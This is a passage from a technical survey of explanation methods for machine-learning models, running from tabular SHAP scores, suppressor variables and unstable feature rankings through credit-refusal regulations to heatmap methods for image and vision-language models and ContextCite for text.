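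TabPFN did less well when the model being explained was built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps. On census data it scored 0.029 against 0.026 for a tree-based method, and explaining 162 predictions took three days instead of 35. On wine data its versions scored between 0.129 and 0.145, against 0.071 for random forests. A method that treats the columns as independent also scored 0.145, so some versions of TabPFN gained nothing by modelling the correlations. Olsen and Christensen call the shortfall on tree-based models marginal, which is fair for the census data but not for the wine data.

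Software for conditional scores usually gives no margin of error. Gnasso derived confidence intervals for a version of these scores that measures each column's importance over a whole dataset. In simulations with 500 rows, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

### Columns that cancel noise

A column can improve a model's predictions without being related to what the model predicts. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model that adjusts for age predicts the disease more accurately, even though age alone doesn't help predict it. Statisticians call such a column a suppressor variable.

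Let s be the part of a patient's blood pressure that is related to the disease and d the part that comes with age, both measured from the average. The blood-pressure column contains x₁ = s + d. The age column, converted to the same units, contains x₂ = d. A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers s exactly.

For a patient with s = 1 and d = 2, blood pressure is 3, age is 2 and the model's output is 1. In a linear model, a column's marginal SHAP score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so blood pressure gets 3 and age gets −2. Age carries no information about s, but a doctor might conclude from its score that this patient's age is strong evidence against the disease.

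Conditional filling-in reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If s and d are independent and have standard normal distributions, the expected value of s given only a blood-pressure reading of 3 is 1.5, while the age reading alone gives no information about s. The scores become 1.25 and −0.25.

Wilming and colleagues worked out formulas for a similar problem, in which two columns share correlated noise and only one is related to the label. SHAP gave the other column, the suppressor, a non-zero score with either kind of filling-in. So did LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles a column and measures the loss of accuracy) and several other methods. Keeping only the top-ranked columns would not solve this, because the suppressor's coefficient can be more than twice the informative column's.

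A few methods did give the suppressor zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each column and the model's output across the data. In the blood-pressure example, the covariance between x₂ and the output is the covariance between d and s, which is 0.

In the wolf photographs, correlation across real examples gave credit to a muzzle that the model did not use. Here, correlation across real patients makes the opposite error, giving no credit to a column that the model depends on. Correlation is misleading about the model in both cases, but it is better than SHAP for finding which columns are associated with the disease.

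Experiments support this. In 2022, Wilming and colleagues used a known linear formula to generate data with 64 features, so they knew which features were related to the label. Most of the explanation methods they tested rated suppressors as important. Members of the group have since built other benchmarks with known answers, including brain scans with artificial lesions and a text dataset balanced by gender.

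Under these tests, a highlighted feature is correct only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property and argue that explanations need it if people are to use them to check models, make discoveries or choose what to change. A method can lack this property without having failed, depending on what it was meant to describe.

### Does the model use the column?

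Defenders of SHAP can reply that the model in the example does use age. Raising the age entry by one unit lowers the output by one. Without the age column, the model can no longer separate s from d, and with the distributions above, the best guess from blood pressure alone leaves half of the variance in s unexplained. The score of −2 correctly describes the model's arithmetic and is wrong only when someone reads it as a statement about the disease.

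This reply is correct, but the output is statistically independent of age. If a patient really grew older, d would rise in both columns and the output would stay the same. The model uses age to remove the effect of age from its output, and Haufe and colleagues argue that examples like this cast doubt on the whole idea of a model basing its decision on a feature.

They apply the point to hiring. Suppose a SHAP chart shows that a hiring model puts a large weight on sex. The model may be treating men and women differently, or it may be correcting another column for differences between men and women that have nothing to do with the job. An auditor cannot tell which from the SHAP score alone.

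Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, propose a remedy for people whose question is about the world. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood-glucose test for diabetes. Glucose depends on diabetes and on the carbohydrates in the breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated across all patients, but they are related among patients with a glucose reading of 130. By the formula, the probability of diabetes in this group is 87% for those who ate 40 grams of carbohydrates, 21% for those who ate 60 grams and 0.04% for those who ate 100 grams. A big breakfast is enough to explain the high reading, so diabetes is less likely. With ordinary Shapley values, eating more carbohydrates therefore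 appears to go with a lower risk of diabetes.

The mistake comes from comparing people who share the same glucose reading, since glucose is an effect of both breakfast and diabetes. *cc-Shapley*, short for causal context Shapley, changes what happens to the other columns. To score column Xⱼ against a set of columns S, it uses

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the target and do(S) means that someone sets the columns in S by hand instead of observing them. If an experimenter fixed a patient's glucose at 130, the reading would reveal nothing about diabetes, and breakfast would have nothing to explain away. Breakfast scores zero, as it should. In Martin and Haufe's experiments, on artificial datasets and one real one, the change made some associations vanish and reversed others.

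The method needs a causal graph of the columns, which observed data alone generally can't determine. It also assumes that the graph omits no hidden common causes. A simpler way to protect against suppressors is to score each column by its own relationship with the target, but this misses columns that matter only in combination. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two coin tosses scored 0 or 1, but each toss carries some information by itself, so the half-signed contract described earlier is a cleaner example. Because cc-Shapley scores concern the target, a bank could learn from them what goes along with repayment, but not why its model refused someone.

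### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The discussion so far has concerned a single fixed model, but banks retrain their models. When two columns carry nearly the same information, retraining can change which one the model relies on. One version may rely mostly on salary and the next mostly on bonuses, with equally good predictions.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that in this situation no ranking of the columns can be all of the following:

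- Faithful: it places one column above another whenever the model gives the first a higher importance score.
- Stable: it is the same for every training run.
- Complete: it decides every pair, without ties.

To prove this, suppose that salary scores higher than bonus in run A and lower in run B. A complete ranking has to put one above the other. If it puts salary above bonus, a stable ranking does the same for run B, which makes it unfaithful to run B. If it puts bonus above salary, it is unfaithful to run A. Caraker and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their importance scores describe a whole dataset (the average size of a column's SHAP scores, for example), but the argument also works for the scores of one applicant.

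The theorem assumes only that two such runs exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist when the columns play interchangeable roles in the data and the training involves chance, though one step of that argument is informal. The ranking of two correlated columns is unstable only if they are about equally important. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, a lending platform, three pairs of columns had correlations between 0.50 and 0.86, but none had an unstable ranking because one column in each pair clearly mattered more. Instability also requires chance in training. When the researchers switched off random sampling in XGBoost, a popular program for building models from decision trees, every run on the same data gave the same ranking, though new data could still change it.

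Caraker and colleagues' numerical bounds need further assumptions. XGBoost uses gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The column that the first tree picks gains an advantage because it captures the signal that the two columns share. They calculate that its importance should be 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of the other column, where ρ is the correlation between them. This assumes that the first column captures all of the shared signal and that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on a column. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.3, but in their experiments the ratio of splits was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. They describe the bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions, which still overstates their accuracy at high correlations.

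To find out how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and looked at pairs of columns with a correlation above 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair had its order reversed in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 columns and 93% of those with 20 or more.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch every unstable pair. But the figure could also be too high. They calculate that a pair with a true reversal rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold, and a wide table may have hundreds of pairs, any one of which is enough for the table to count toward the 68%. The survey shows that unstable pairs are common in public datasets, but not that most of a typical ranking is unreliable.

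Conditional filling-in does not stabilize the ranking of the two columns if they have equal effects and the same position in the causal graph. If their effects differ, the ranking can become stable, but it is unclear how large the difference has to be. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differed by 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

### Averaging over many models

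As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different random seeds and averaging their SHAP scores. Interchangeable columns then get nearly equal scores and should be reported as tied. This gives up completeness for stability.

They recommend averaging over at least 25 models. With 25, the order of correlated columns flipped less than 1% of the time in one test on artificial data. In another, it flipped 3% to 4% of the time, compared with 16% to 19% for single models. The order can be less stable on real data. In a well-known breast-cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order still flipped 29.8% of the time with 25 models.

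The number of models needed for a flip rate of 5% is about 2.71σ²/Δ², where Δ is the difference between the two columns' average scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For the breast-cancer pair, this is about 120. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but their experiment seems to have had only 50 models to draw on. If so, only one average was possible, and no flip could have occurred.

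Training 25 models takes 25 times as much computation as training one. This is often practical for tables of moderate size. With 500 columns, training 20 models and checking all the correlated pairs took under two and a half minutes. Starting with five models and adding more only where a pair looks unstable brings the average down to about 12, by the researchers' estimate.

A less obvious drawback is that the average describes what models of this kind tend to rely on when trained on these data, not what the model in use relies on. This suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements matter for diagnosing cancer, but an applicant turned down by one particular model may need an explanation of that model.

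### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

This requirement favours marginal filling-in, because conditional scores could lead a lender to cite an applicant's rent when its model does not use rent. Suppressors, however, are legitimate reasons, because the commentary requires a lender to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness.

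The commentary is less strict about baselines. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed, with all applicants, or by any other method that gives substantially similar results. In the earlier example of the applicant with three missed payments, a similar choice of baseline decided whether missed payments or salary looked like the main reason.

Retraining a model can also change its explanations. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were refused, the top reason differed between models. The most common swap was between salary and bonus. Averaging the scores gave everyone a stable top reason, though for 12.3% it was a tie between income columns.

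Caraker and colleagues call such instability a compliance risk, but it may not break the rule. If a lender uses one model, the reasons from that model are the actual reasons, even if another training run would have produced different ones. The average over 25 models is steadier, but 24 of those models never scored the applicant, so a factor that ranks high in the average could have played little part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues also suggest naming correlated factors jointly in the notice. A lender could do this with the model it uses by giving the income columns a single score and citing income. The reason would then be true of that model and less likely to change when the model is retrained.

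The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case that began when a mobile-phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might meet the duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation concerns altered inputs, so marginal scores come closer to providing it than conditional scores do, though rerunning the model on a changed form provides it directly.

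The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means. The AI Act classes most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires providers to warn the companies that use their systems about known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Caraker and colleagues interpret this duty as covering unstable explanations. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

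## Explaining a prediction from an image

Explanations of image classifiers score places in a photograph rather than named columns in a table, such as salary. They therefore usually take the form of a heatmap, which lies over the photograph and is brightest where the pixels counted most towards the output. Some methods compute the heatmap from the network's internal calculations, which is fast but requires access to them. Others cover parts of the photograph and rerun the model, as LIME does.

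### The plain gradient

In a linear model, a pixel's coefficient gives the change in the score when the pixel gets brighter. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the fact that a linear model approximates it close to any one photograph x₀:

f(x) ≈ w·x + b, with w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

The gradient w has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. The heatmap shows the largest of the three, ignoring the sign. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the values for all pixels.

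The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

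*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots an image classifier's score as a photograph gradually emerges from a plain baseline image. The score for the correct class often rises early and then flattens, so small changes to the object in the complete picture hardly affect it.

Gradient maps also tend to be noisy. SmoothGrad, a common variant, adds random noise to several copies of the photograph and averages their gradients. VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients instead.

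### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is to add up the gradients along the whole way from a baseline image x′ to the photograph x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the photograph fades in. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i along this path, and the first factor is the change in the pixel's value. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The input changes by 2, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

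The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), as Shapley values do. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up and using more steps if they do not.

A picture with two pixels is enough to show how much the baseline matters. Let 0 be black and 1 be white, and let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂)

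This crude killer whale detector scores highest when a white patch lies next to black skin. For the photograph, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the score is 1. The partial derivatives are ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = −x₁.

With a black baseline, (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, 0). The gradient for the white pixel is 1 all the way, so IG₁ = (1 − 0) × 1 = 1. The gradient for the black pixel is −α, which averages −½, so IG₂ = (0 − 0) × (−½) = 0. The black pixel gets no credit, although turning it white would take the score from 1 to 0. The same calculation with other baselines gives:

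| Baseline | Model's score for the baseline | White pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (½, ½) | ¼ | ⅜ | ⅜ |

Every row adds up correctly. The zeros come from the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which is 0 for any pixel the same colour as the baseline, however the network uses that pixel. The same happens with real photographs. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, a heatmap for a correctly classified killer whale left out the black parts of the animal.

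Integrated Gradients can also disagree with Shapley values when both use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit, because it remains the smaller one as both inputs increase from the baseline to their actual values. Shapley values give each input ½, because neither raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

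### Choosing an image baseline

A good baseline would contain no information about the object, and the model would score all classes equally when given it. Integrated Gradients usually uses a black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares several alternatives, all with drawbacks. The image that differs most from the photograph shares no pixel values with it but still contains a lot of information about it, as a photographic negative does. A blurred baseline gives little credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, though averaging over many noise images reduces this problem.

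*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common baselines remove information and whether the resulting images stay close to what the network normally processes. No baseline did well on both. Even when the baseline filled the whole picture, the network confidently predicted a class in most cases. The paper proposes searching for an image that leaves the network's last internal layer at zero. This improved the trade-off, but each network then needs its own baseline, which makes heatmaps harder to compare between networks.

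### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a feature map that records where its pattern occurs. Later layers do the same to the earlier maps, so the last ones respond to complicated patterns but have low resolution, often only 7 × 7 cells. *Grad-CAM* (2016) builds its heatmap from these last maps, A¹, A² and so on:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

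heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ is how much a small increase in feature map k changes the score, averaged over the map's Z cells. Suppose one map responds to fur and has a weight of 0.5 for "dog", and another responds to grass and has a weight of −0.2. A cell with a fur value of 4 and a grass value of 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with a fur value of 0 and a grass value of 3 gets −0.6. Grad-CAM replaces negative values with 0, so the heatmap doesn't show evidence against the class.

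Grad-CAM needs no baseline and produces smooth blobs instead of scattered dots. The blobs are smooth because Grad-CAM enlarges the grid. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each of the 7 × 7 cells covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the blob cannot follow the outline of a dog. Grad-CAM also averages the gradient over all cells, so if fur raises the score in the middle of the picture and lowers it at the edge, it applies the same average weight in both places.

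### Covering parts of the picture

Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to find the important parts of a scene, slides a grey square across the photograph. The score for each position is

f(x) − f(x with the square in place)

This directly measures how removing one patch changes the model's prediction when the rest of the image stays the same. Like any method that removes one region at a time, it can miss evidence that appears twice, such as the two dogs described earlier.

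*RISE* (2018) hides many places at once. It draws thousands of random masks on a coarse grid, enlarges them to the size of the picture, shifts them slightly and runs the model on each masked copy. The score of pixel i is

aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) × Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

where M is the mask, Mᵢ is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if not, and ⊙ multiplies the picture by the mask pixel by pixel. Enlarging the grid blurs the edges of the masks, but Covert and colleagues show that, apart from this, aᵢ is simply the model's average output when pixel i is visible.

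RISE is therefore closely related to LIME. The average output when a pixel is visible equals the overall average plus Cov(f, Mᵢ)/E[Mᵢ]. The overall average is the same for every pixel, so all differences in the heatmap come from the correlation between a pixel's visibility and the output. An irrelevant pixel scores the overall average, not 0. For example, if the output is 1 whenever one region is visible and 0 otherwise, and each region is visible in half of the copies, that region scores 1 and all the others score ½. A pixel's score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores in the same RISE map.

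### Where, but not what

All these methods show where the evidence for a prediction is in the image, but not what that evidence is. Suppose three models recognise tigers, one by the colour orange, one by stripes and one by the outline of a large cat. A grey square over the tiger removes all three cues, so occlusion can produce the same heatmap for all three models. The models would respond differently to a blue tiger, but occlusion never tests one. A gradient map also discards some relevant information, because it keeps only the largest of the three colour values for each pixel.

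To find out which property of an image affects a prediction, researchers have to change that property and leave the others alone. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labeled a picture as one of the two objects, the label matched the texture 78% of the time. People's labels matched the shape 96% of the time. A heatmap that highlights the cat in an ordinary photograph would not show whether the model had used the cat's shape or its texture.

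Readers easily infer which property of an image a network uses from the location of the highlighted pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive scores and the interiors negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. This hypothesis is reasonable, but testing it would require images in which only the boundary changed.

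Heatmaps are most useful when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. For some pictures of horses, the heatmap highlighted a source tag in the corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed that the classifier relied on the tag by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

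Medical images have similar problems. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network that correctly identified the hospital system behind a chest X-ray more than 99.9% of the time. Heatmaps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture, among other features. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another. A network could therefore predict pneumonia quite well in the combined data by identifying the hospital system.

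More recent work has found shortcuts in other kinds of models and images. Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that shortcuts are widespread in image models trained without labels, which many other systems build on. In 2026, Telnoff and colleagues exposed another shortcut, identification codes on scanned documents.

A model may be using a shortcut even if its heatmap highlights the right object. For example, a slight difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines would affect the whole image, like the sepia tone described earlier, so no corner would stand out in the heatmap.

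### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Researchers developed most of these methods on convolutional networks. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and use attention weights to determine how much each patch's representation draws on the others. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether the same methods work on both kinds of model.

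They compared 13 methods: six based on gradients and two based on attention, plus Grad-CAM, its successor Grad-CAM++, occlusion, RISE and LIME. The eight networks were ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids of different designs. They used each method to explain the network's own prediction for the same 1,000 photographs, kept the photographs the same size, and processed all the heatmaps the same way. The two attention methods worked on only one network, ViT-B/16, which is close to the original vision transformer.

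The first test of location was the pointing game, which measures how often the brightest pixel in the heatmap falls inside a rectangle drawn around the object. A random pixel would score about 0.6. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 on ResNet-50 and 0.64 on ViT-B/16, while Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 on ResNet-50 to 0.49 on ViT-B/16. Grad-CAM did well on most transformers but came last on the larger EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute.

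Nishankar and colleagues correlated the rankings of the methods between every pair of networks. Identical rankings would give a correlation of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT was only 0.17. A method's rank on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a transformer.

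The pointing game also made Grad-CAM look better than it is. The rectangles covered 59% of the picture on average and the objects only 18%, so most of a typical rectangle was background. The objects also tended to be near the centre, so any method that produces a compact blob there will score well, even if the blob fits the object poorly. Nishankar and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which measures the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls on or inside the object's exact outline. A uniform map would score 0.18 on this test.

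| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in rectangle | Grad-CAM: share on object | VarGrad: share on object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

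The maps that received perfect scores of 1.00 had only 51% to 60% of their brightness on the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM still fails on EfficientViT under the stricter test. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this failure to linear attention, which lets every location use information from the whole picture and flattens the final feature maps. That may be part of the reason, but Grad-CAM does well on ViT-B/16, which also lets every location use information from the whole picture. The networks also range in size from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of design from that of size.

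Both location tests assume that the network relies on the object. For the horse classifier, an accurate heatmap would highlight the source tag and score badly. A low score can therefore mean either that the heatmap is wrong or that the network uses the background. The benchmark also included a standard faithfulness test, but its results were too noisy to distinguish the methods (p = 0.57).

The methods differed greatly in speed. Grad-CAM took 27 milliseconds per picture and the plain gradient took 32, while Integrated Gradients took 0.48 seconds, RISE 0.67, LIME 1.5 and occlusion 11. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the slow methods bring little practical gain. But they ran the stricter location test only on gradient methods and the two versions of Grad-CAM, so their conclusion about occlusion, RISE and LIME depends on the flawed rectangles.

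Covering regions did have an advantage in another task, assigning a class to every pixel. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found that heatmaps made by covering regions were best at finding pixels whose removal lowered the network's confidence, while gradient maps were faster and more stable. The comparison somewhat favours the covering method, because the test also covers pixels and measures the drop in confidence.

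### Models that answer in text

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has its own probability, so it can have its own heatmap. But some tokens depend little on the picture. After "the cat sat on the", a model may well produce "mat" whatever the picture shows. There is no standard method yet for explaining these models' answers, and researchers still use Grad-CAM and attention maps alongside several newer approaches.

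The approaches that need the least computation read the model's internal values. One of them, the logit lens, scores each image patch by how strongly its internal state indicates the token being explained. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) gives the score of patch i as the token's entry in W·zᵢ, where zᵢ is the patch's internal state and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final state into a score for each token. A high score for "cat" shows that the patch carries information related to that word, but not that the model's answer depended on the patch.

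In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead add up what each patch contributes directly to the token's score through attention, which requires no extra runs of the model. In a test on captions for 1,000 photographs, removing the 5% of pixels that this method ranked highest lowered the likelihood of the caption to 71, compared with 86 for Grad-CAM, on a scale where the original picture scores 100 and a blank one 0. They then trained a model with a reward for heatmaps that fell inside rectangles people had drawn around the relevant parts of pictures, and its answers improved too. After such training, though, a heatmap in the right place is weaker evidence that the model relies on that place, because the training rewarded the heatmap itself.

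Covering regions gives more direct evidence but takes much more computation. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced EAGLE, which divides the picture into regions and ranks them one by one. At each step it picks the region that does most to make the chosen words likely when shown and unlikely when hidden. Ranking n regions takes n(n + 1)/2 evaluations, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Explaining a caption took over four minutes with one model, against 15 seconds for a method based on Grad-CAM. However, EAGLE used less than half the memory and did better in tests that removed or restored the highest-ranked regions.

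EAGLE also estimates how much each word depends on the picture. It restores the regions in order and, at each step, adds the difference between the word's probability and its lowest value. If the probability goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. If it stays at 0.9 throughout, the total is 0, and the word probably came from the surrounding text. When a model reported an object that was not in the picture, EAGLE could find regions that had led to the mistake, and hiding a few of them corrected it.

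Many methods score the picture and the question together, and the text then tends to get the highest scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly counted two dogs, but two existing methods put no image patch among their ten most important tokens. Many of those tokens were option letters and punctuation. Part of the problem is that these models often write out their reasoning before answering, so evidence from the picture reaches the answer through many intermediate words. In a question about an officer, the patch showing the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when the researchers counted only its direct contribution to the answer, and 2nd when they added up all the indirect routes.

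Their method, VTRACE, does this addition and then corrects the balance between picture and text. It measures how far the log-probability of the response falls when it hides the picture, the text or both, and uses Shapley's rule to divide the drop from hiding both between the picture and the text. If the drops are 3, 5 and 6, the picture's share is ½(3 + 6 − 5) = 2 and the text's is ½(5 + 6 − 3) = 4. In this case, VTRACE rescales the patch scores so that the picture receives a third of the total.

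Across six sets of visual questions, VTRACE did better than seven other methods in tests that removed or restored the highest-ranked tokens. Some of this advantage was expected, since the correction and the tests both use the likelihood of the response. But VTRACE also led when Yuan and colleagues ranked only patches, whose relative order the correction cannot change. On one of the six sets, it scored 0.600 for restoring patches, compared with 0.563 for the next best method. The improvement therefore does not come only from giving the picture a larger share.

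## Explaining the output of a text model, alone or with other data

Anyone who explains a text model's output has to choose which pieces of text to score, how to remove them and which part of the output to explain. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same output.

### Units, removals and outputs

Tokens are often too small to be useful units of explanation. A surname might be split into four tokens, and separate scores for its parts mean little to a reader. Words are easier to interpret. In a long document, sentences may be the best units, because a sentence usually contains a complete claim and there are fewer of them to test. But a score for a whole sentence doesn't show which word in it mattered.

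Deleting a word can change what the other words mean. Suppose a model gives these scores to the sentence "It never gets dull" and its shortened versions:

| Text | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| It never gets dull | 0.9 |
| It gets dull | 0.1 |
| It never gets | 0.4 |
| It gets | 0.5 |

Deleting "dull" lowers the score of the full sentence by 0.5 but raises the score of "It gets dull" by 0.4, so the word looks like praise in the first and criticism in the second. The Shapley value of "dull" is the average of its two contributions, ½(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.05. A reader who saw only this number would think the word hardly mattered.

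Masking replaces the word with a placeholder token. The sentence keeps its length, and the model may infer the missing word from the rest. The result of rewriting depends on the new wording. Comparing the original with "It always gets dull" is very different from comparing it with "It rarely gets dull". Even a replacement that looks neutral may affect the result. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, replaced articles, prepositions and punctuation marks with line breaks, and they warn that line breaks carry their own meaning for some models.

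A classifier's prediction can be explained through a single score, but a chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs long. The usual solution is to treat the answer as fixed and explain its probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Researchers generally use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They can also explain a single statement in the answer by summing only its tokens' log probabilities and treating everything before it as given.

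The probability of an answer measures how likely its exact wording is. If the original answer is "the company made a loss" and removing a passage makes the model more likely to write "the firm lost money" instead, the probability of the original answer falls although the meaning stays the same.

### Leaving words out and following gradients

The simplest method is occlusion applied to text: it leaves out one unit at a time, and it too misses evidence that appears twice.

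Gradient methods are faster, but a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. So these methods work on the list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, into which the model converts each token. Adding up the absolute gradients for a word's vector gives the word a single score. For example, a word with a two-number vector and a gradient of (0.3, −0.4) would score 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

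Such a score has no sign, so it can't show whether the word counted for or against the output. The gradient also describes tiny changes to the word's vector, which usually produce vectors that represent no word. Deleting the word or swapping it for another may have a quite different effect.

### Tracing a statement to the sentences behind it

People often give a language model a long document and ask a question about it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method for finding the sentences in the document that led to a particular statement in the answer. It resembles LIME, but gives every altered copy the same weight:

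1. ContextCite splits the document into sentences.
2. It makes copies of the document, keeping or deleting each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. For each copy, it computes the probability p that the model would produce the original statement, and converts p to log(p/(1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear surrogate better than one that stops at 0 and 1.
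4. It fits a linear surrogate to the results. The coefficient of each sentence is its score.

The surrogate minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where yᵢ is the converted probability for copy i, vᵢ records which sentences the copy contains, w holds the scores and b is a constant. The penalty at the end, known as LASSO, pushes small scores to exactly zero.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 copies were enough for a document of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression could not estimate 98 scores from 32 results. LASSO can if only a few sentences matter, because the number of copies it needs grows roughly with k log d, where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. Here, two sentences accounted for most of the variation, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects.

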